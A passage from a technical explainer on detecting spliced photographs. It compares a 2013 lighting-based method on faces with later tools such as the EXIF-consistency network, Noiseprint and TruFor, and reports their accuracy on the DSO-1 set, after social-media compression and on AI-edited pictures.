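If the SVM classifies a picture as spliced, the software uses Grad-CAM to show where. Grad-CAM works backward from the network's output to its last convolutional layer and calculates how much each part of the map contributed. The software then applies a threshold to the resulting heat map to mark the suspicious region. An examiner should be careful with this region because it shows which parts of the map influenced the network most, and these are not necessarily the parts that someone pasted in.

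Pomari and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 96%. Their poster lists three test sets: DSO-1, DSI-1 and a collection of spliced pictures from Columbia University. In the procedure on the poster, users don't draw boxes around faces. This saves work and avoids the problem of loose boxes, but it also means that no one decides which faces ought to match. In the birthday picture from the last section, a user would have no chance to exclude the woman by the window.

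The higher accuracies would make a flag more reliable, but many flags could still be wrong. If 5 in 100 pictures were spliced, and errors were equally common on spliced and original pictures, about 22% of flags would be right at 84% accuracy, 45% at 94%, and 56% at 96%.

### An independent test

Researchers outside the group have also tested illuminant maps on the DSO-1 pictures. Vidyadharan and Thampi (2018), in *Evaluating color and texture features for forgery localization from illuminant maps*, used the 55 spliced pictures in the set that have more than two faces. They already knew each picture was spliced and tried to find the false face. Their method, which is not trained on spliced pictures, computes a descriptor for each face in the illuminant map, measures the distances between the descriptors, and selects the face that differs most from the others.

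The best descriptor was Local Phase Quantization (LPQ), which describes fine texture. It found the false face in 39 of the 55 pictures (70.91%) using gray-world maps, and in 36 using IIC maps.

These results can't be compared directly with the 79% or the 94%. Vidyadharan and Thampi used no original pictures, so their method could not raise a false alarm on one. Their task is also harder to get right by guessing. The pictures have about three and a half faces on average, so a random choice would be right about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess about whether a DSO-1 picture is spliced. But 70.91% is the best result from many combinations of descriptors, distance measures and maps, so some of its lead may be luck.

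The same descriptor did badly on other pictures. Vidyadharan and Thampi tried it on two sets in which one person's face replaces another's. Using gray-world maps, it found 29.09% of the false faces in one set and 27.50% in the other, which is close to guessing. Features from a neural network trained for another purpose found 56.36% and 52.50%, but they did worse than LPQ on DSO-1. An examiner with a new picture would not know which descriptor to trust. The researchers note that the DSO-1 pictures are uncompressed and show faces more clearly.

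### Light or traces of editing

The classifiers may respond partly to traces of editing as well as to light. Every spliced picture in DSO-1 has gone through an image editor, and none of the originals has. Shrinking a figure to fit the scene, smoothing its edges or changing its color also changes the fine grain of the picture. This can alter the illuminant map even if the light was the same, because the borders of the superpixels and the estimates inside them both depend on small differences between neighboring pixels. A classifier that had learned to recognize such traces could do well on DSO-1 and fairly well on DSI-1, where the fakes have also gone through an editor.

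The drop from 79% to about 64% in the JPEG test doesn't show whether the classifier relied on light or on fine traces of editing. Compression wipes out many of those traces, so a classifier that relied on them should get much worse, but it also disturbs the superpixels, so one that relied on light should get worse too.

The results of Vidyadharan and Thampi give some reason for doubt. On the gray-world maps of DSO-1, where texture worked best, the color descriptors found only 31 to 35% of the false faces with the researchers' distance measure, hardly better than guessing. Vidyadharan and Thampi suggest that differences in color are usually too subtle to detect unless the two photographs were taken in drastically different light, such as indoors and outdoors. They may be right, but we would see the same pattern if the texture came from editing. On IIC maps, the best color descriptors found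 58.18%, so color seems to carry some information there. Part of that information could come from the white balance of different cameras, which would still be good evidence of a splice.

A better test would use edited pictures in which the light is still consistent. These could include splices of two photographs taken minutes apart with the same camera under the same lamp, and originals in which someone had cut out a face, resized it slightly and pasted it back. A method that responds only to light should flag neither. The 2013 experiments included no such pictures. The same doubt applies to the 2018 version, perhaps more strongly, because a network that learns directly from the maps will use any pattern that separates the two classes.

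The cause of a flag may not matter much to an examiner who is only deciding whether to investigate a picture further. It matters a great deal in court, because these tests don't support testimony that two people stood under different lamps. It also matters for genuine group portraits in which a photographer has retouched one person's skin, since a classifier that responds to editing could flag them as splices.

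## When to use a deep-learning localization tool instead

The 2013 method needs at least two faces that shared a light source, and it gives one verdict on the whole picture. Most newer tools are neural networks that use other clues and map the suspicious pixels, so they can also examine a picture of a car, a street sign or a single person. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) lists what 14 earlier tools rely on, which includes JPEG compression, camera processing and editing, but not light.

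Each processing step between the sensor and the file leaves faint traces in a photograph. Most sensors record only one color at each pixel. The camera fills in the other two from neighboring pixels, which produces a weak repeating pattern. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a grid. If someone pastes a figure from another JPEG picture at a random position, its grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the surrounding one.

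Rocha also co-authored a paper on this approach, *Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its network searches for places where editing has broken the repeating pattern between neighboring pixels.

### A network that compares camera settings

Huh, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting Fake News*, trained a network to find splices without showing it any spliced pictures. They used EXIF data, the notes a camera writes into each file about itself and its settings. An examiner usually has no reliable EXIF data for a forged picture. The network therefore learns to judge from the pixels alone whether two patches would have the same EXIF entries. It works as follows:

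1. The researchers drew patches of 128 by 128 pixels from 400,000 photographs on Flickr. Two identical copies of ResNet-50, the network in the 2018 Campinas version, turn a pair of patches into two lists of 4,096 numbers. Further layers compare the lists and estimate, for each of 80 EXIF entries, the probability that the patches share the same value.
2. The researchers also recompressed, blurred and resized the training patches. Half the time both patches got the same treatment, and half the time they got different ones. The network learned to tell these cases apart, which adds three estimates and makes 83 in total.
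3. A small second network combines the 83 estimates into one consistency score. It learned to do this by predicting whether two patches came from the same photograph.
4. For a new picture, the software lays out a grid with 25 patches along the longer side and compares every patch with every other. A picture with the proportions of those in DSO-1 has 25 × 18 = 450 patches, or 101,025 pairs. Each patch then has its own map of how well the rest of the picture matches it.
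5. An algorithm called mean shift finds the pattern that most of these maps have in common. The result is the consistency map.

Suppose the forger of the birthday picture cut D out of a photograph from a different phone. The patches on A, B, C, the table and the wall match one another but not the patches on D. Most of the 450 maps therefore have a gap in the shape of D, and so does the final map. The patches on the woman in the doorway should match the others, whatever the color of the light from the window, because the same camera photographed her.

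The map divides the picture into two regions but does not show which one was pasted in. The researchers assume it is the smaller one. If the forger had pasted all four people into a different room, this rule might pick the wrong region, but the outline could still be right. The 2013 method would miss that forgery.

The network sometimes wrongly flags overexposed skies, because a plain white area carries no trace of the camera. It can miss small splices because its grid is coarse. If someone copies an object within a single photograph, the EXIF entries all match, and only a difference in editing can reveal the copy.

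Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell which visual cues the network uses. The entry it predicted best was "UserComment," a free-text field where camera makers put codes and photo apps leave notes such as "Processed with VSCOcam." The network may therefore have learned to recognize the effects of particular apps as well as those of cameras.

### Noiseprint and TruFor

*Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) converts a photograph into an image of the traces its camera left. Cozzolino and Verdoliva started with a network that extracts noise from photographs and retrained it on patches from many cameras. Two patches should give similar results only if they come from the same camera model and the same position in the frame. Position matters because traces such as the JPEG grid vary from pixel to pixel. The method can therefore detect a splice between two photographs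 from the same phone if the pasted figure has moved within the frame. A separate algorithm then divides the image of the traces into a main part and an anomalous part.

TruFor builds on Noiseprint with an improved fingerprint, Noiseprint++, which also separates patches with different editing histories. Guillaro and colleagues trained it with 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes to brightness or contrast. A second network combines the fingerprint with the ordinary color picture. Unlike Noiseprint, this network learned from altered pictures, but none came from DSO-1.

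TruFor returns a map of anomalies, a map of how far to trust each part of that map, and a single score for the whole picture. The trust map is needed because genuine photographs also contain anomalies, for example in very dark or uniform areas. An examiner should check the score first. If it indicates a genuine picture, Guillaro and colleagues advise discarding the anomaly map, since it contains only random irregularities.

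### DSO-1 as a test for other tools

The researchers behind these three tools all tested them on DSO-1, and it is still in use. *DF-Net* (2025), *SDiFL* (2025) and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision*, all include its spliced pictures or copies of them. The usual measure is the F1 score, which compares the pixels a tool marks with those that someone altered:

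$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of altered pixels the tool marks, $FP$ the number of genuine pixels it marks, and $FN$ the number of altered pixels it misses. Suppose a pasted figure covers 100,000 pixels and the tool marks 80,000, of which 60,000 belong to the figure. The score is 120,000 / (120,000 + 20,000 + 40,000), or 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect map.

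The software counts a pixel as altered if its value is above a threshold. Some researchers use the best threshold for each picture, which they can find only because they already know which pixels were altered. An examiner doesn't know that, so the score at a fixed threshold is more realistic. The table gives both scores, along with the AUC for whole pictures where available. The numbers for the three tools from 2018 and 2022 come from tests by Guillaro and colleagues.

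| Tool | Year | Training pictures | F1, best threshold | F1, fixed threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campinas method | 2013 | Other pictures from DSO-1 | – | – | 86.3% |
| Huh and colleagues | 2018 | Unaltered photographs | 0.58 | 0.44 | 76.4% |
| Noiseprint | 2018 | Unaltered photographs | 0.81 | 0.44 | 82.1% |
| TruFor | 2022 | Unaltered photographs, then altered ones from other sets | 0.97 | 0.93 | 98.4% |
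| *SDiFL* | 2025 | About 830,000 pictures from other sets | – | 0.40 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Other sets, with only rough marks on the altered areas | – | 0.10 to 0.40 | – |

(The original papers give somewhat lower F1 scores at the best threshold. Huh and colleagues got 0.52 on 94 pictures from the set, and Cozzolino and Verdoliva got 0.78.)

The F1 scores can't be compared with the 2013 method's AUC, because F1 measures how well a tool outlines a splice in a picture that has one, while AUC measures how well it separates spliced pictures from originals. A tool that outlined every splice perfectly but marked equally suspicious areas in every original would have an F1 score of 1 and an AUC of about 50%. On DSO-1, the network PSCC-Net outlined splices better than ManTraNet, another network (F1 of 0.73 against 0.54 at the best threshold), but its AUC was lower, at 65.0% against 87.4%.

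Average precision, another common measure, has the same problem. It is the share of marked pixels that are really altered, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing scores the same as the altered share of the pixels, which may be 10% or 15%, rather than 50%. On this measure, Huh and colleagues report 0.51 for their network, and Cozzolino and Verdoliva report 0.73 for Noiseprint.

The AUCs in the last column are more comparable, since they measure the same thing on the same set. Surprisingly, of the 15 tools that Guillaro and colleagues tested, only TruFor and ManTraNet have a higher AUC than the 2013 method. But the 2013 method relied on a person to mark the faces, and it was trained on other pictures from DSO-1. The same few people made all of those splices, probably with the same software and habits, so a classifier can learn their habits along with the signs of splicing. The other tools were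 not trained on DSO-1, so their results are a better guide to how they would do on forgeries made by other people.

Training a network on part of a dataset does not guarantee good results on the rest. Huh and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the DSO-1 splices and half of each of two other datasets. It reached an average precision of only 0.18 on the remaining DSO-1 pictures.

Nobody trained TruFor to compare the light on faces, yet it separates the spliced pictures in DSO-1 from the authentic ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 98.4%. The spliced pictures must therefore contain strong traces of something besides light. The Campinas classifiers could have learned to respond to those traces rather than to light, though TruFor's result doesn't prove that they did.

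DSO-1 is also an easy test for such tools. Cozzolino and Verdoliva call it "a simple dataset, with large splicings and uncompressed images." Noiseprint has an F1 score of 0.78 on DSO-1 but averages 0.44 over nine sets. TruFor's score at the fixed threshold falls from 0.93 on DSO-1 to 0.40 on NIST16, a set with more varied editing.

It is odd, then, that Li and colleagues found DSO-1 so hard. They retrained 11 earlier networks from 2024 to 2026 under the same conditions, and none scored above 0.34. The network that Rocha co-authored scored 0.18 at best. For comparison, a tool that simply marked every pixel would score at most about 0.25. (The weakest tool in the tests of Cozzolino and Verdoliva scored 0.25 at its best threshold, and the lowest threshold marks everything.)

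One likely reason is that Li and colleagues shrink pictures to 416 by 416 pixels, which leaves less than 6% of the pixels of a DSO-1 picture and destroys most of the fine traces. The training pictures may matter too. A newer network is not necessarily a better choice for an examiner with a large original file.

### Copies from social media

Social networks and messaging apps shrink and recompress uploaded pictures. *SDiFL* gives F1 scores for several tools on DSO-1 pictures before and after they passed through four platforms. CAT-Net, one of the tools in the table, is a network that checks for traces of JPEG compression.

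| Tool | Original | Facebook | Weibo | WeChat | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CAT-Net | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *SDiFL* | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

TruFor loses more than half its score on images sent through WhatsApp. Guillaro and colleagues found a similar drop in their own test, from 0.93 to 0.47. The score of SDiFL, a network built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, hardly changes. But SDiFL also does poorly on the originals, and it beats TruFor only on the WhatsApp images, by a negligible margin.

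WhatsApp lowers TruFor's score less on some other pictures. On the CASIA v1 set, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.71. *CBDiff* (2025) reports an average TruFor score of 0.56 after WhatsApp on three sets that do not include DSO-1. The DSO-1 pictures are large and uncompressed, so they probably lose more detail when sent through WhatsApp.

Guillaro and colleagues also tested whether TruFor's verdict on a whole picture stays accurate after the picture is resized and recompressed. On pictures they had edited themselves, TruFor classified 90.5% correctly before either treatment, 91% after resizing, and 67.5% after both. The 2013 method lost much of its accuracy under JPEG compression too. Although the two tests used different pictures and treatments, neither tool can be trusted much on a heavily compressed copy.

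The tests of the 2013 method don't support the idea that lighting clues survive compression better than the camera's traces, but one test of TruFor gives some evidence for it. Guillaro and colleagues ran one version of their network on the fingerprint alone and another on the ordinary color picture alone. The fingerprint version outlined the altered areas better on undamaged files (0.97 against 0.92), but the color version did better after resizing and recompression (0.76 against 0.65). Something in the visible picture survives better than the camera's traces. It may include mismatched light, but it could just as well be odd edges or shapes.

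### Pictures edited with AI

Many forgers can now mark a face, describe what should replace it, and have an image generator fill in the area, without needing a second photograph. Guillaro and colleagues note that such generators can adapt the insertion to the lighting of the scene, though they mention this as background and did not test it. If this holds for the color of light on skin, the new face will match its neighbors and the 2013 method will miss it. But a face that looks right to a person could still stand out in an illuminant map. Finding out would require a test on group pictures in which a generator had replaced one of the faces, because people made the splices in DSO-1 from real photographs.

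Localization networks also have trouble with these edits. On CocoGlide, a set of pictures with objects from an image generator, TruFor's F1 score was 0.52 and its AUC was 75.2%. *SDiFL* reports the best result on another AI-edited set, GRE, with a score of only 0.12.

A network that works well on hand-made splices may do poorly on AI edits, or the other way around. *Impostor* (2026) tests several networks on both. Each score is the overlap between the area the network marked and the area that was altered, as a percentage of their combined area. SparseViT scored 89% on hand-made splices from Columbia University but only 25% on AutoSplice, a set of AI edits. Another network scored 34% on the Columbia splices and 70% on AutoSplice.

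A network's performance also depends on the kind of edit. In *GIFTBench* (2026), a version of TruFor trained only on added objects scored 0.89 on added objects, 0.73 on replaced ones and 0.51 on removed ones. An examiner should find out what a network was trained on before relying on it.

Asking a general-purpose AI model is easier than installing a forensic tool, but no more reliable. According to *Impostor*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged 98% of the Columbia pictures correctly, but only 50% of those in SID-Set, a collection of real and AI-altered pictures. Newer models may do better. On *So-Fake* (2025), a test with pictures from social media and commercial generators, even the best specialized system averaged only 72% accuracy across the classes of picture.

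If an image generator made the entire picture, there is no splice to find. Guillaro and colleagues state that TruFor cannot detect such pictures, and the Campinas methods were not designed for them either, so an examiner needs a different kind of detector.

### Which tool for which picture

If the examiner has the original file of the birthday picture, TruFor is the better place to start. It did better than the 2013 method on DSO-1 without having trained on it, doesn't need boxes drawn around faces, and takes about a second on a picture of that size. It can also examine the woman in the doorway. TruFor is also a sensible choice when the suspected splice is an object or a single person, although the method with hand-marked surfaces is another option in those cases.

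A flag from TruFor still needs checking. Over seven test sets, TruFor caught 66% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 9% of the originals at its standard threshold. These figures are almost the same as those of the 2013 method on DSO-1, so most flags would again be false alarms if few pictures were altered. Three other leading networks wrongly flagged between 58% and 82% of the originals.

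Harmless retouching can set off TruFor too, so the examiner has to work out what the change did to the meaning of the picture.

The color of the light is most useful where the camera's traces can't help. If a forger prints the finished splice and photographs the print, a single camera has recorded every pixel, so a tool that looks for a second camera should find little. The difference in light between the faces would remain, at least in part. The same reasoning applies to a scan of an old paper print. This follows from how the tools work, but it would need testing, because printing and scanning also change colors.

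If the examiner has only a WhatsApp copy, both kinds of tool are weak, and it is worth running both on the faces. Suppose 5 in 100 pictures are spliced, each tool performs as well as it did on the undamaged test pictures, and their errors are independent. An examiner who acted only when both tools flagged a picture would be right about 74% of the time, but would catch only 44% of the splices. The results would be worse on compressed copies, and the errors may not be independent. If the 2013 classifier responds partly to traces of editing, the same harmless retouching could set off both tools.
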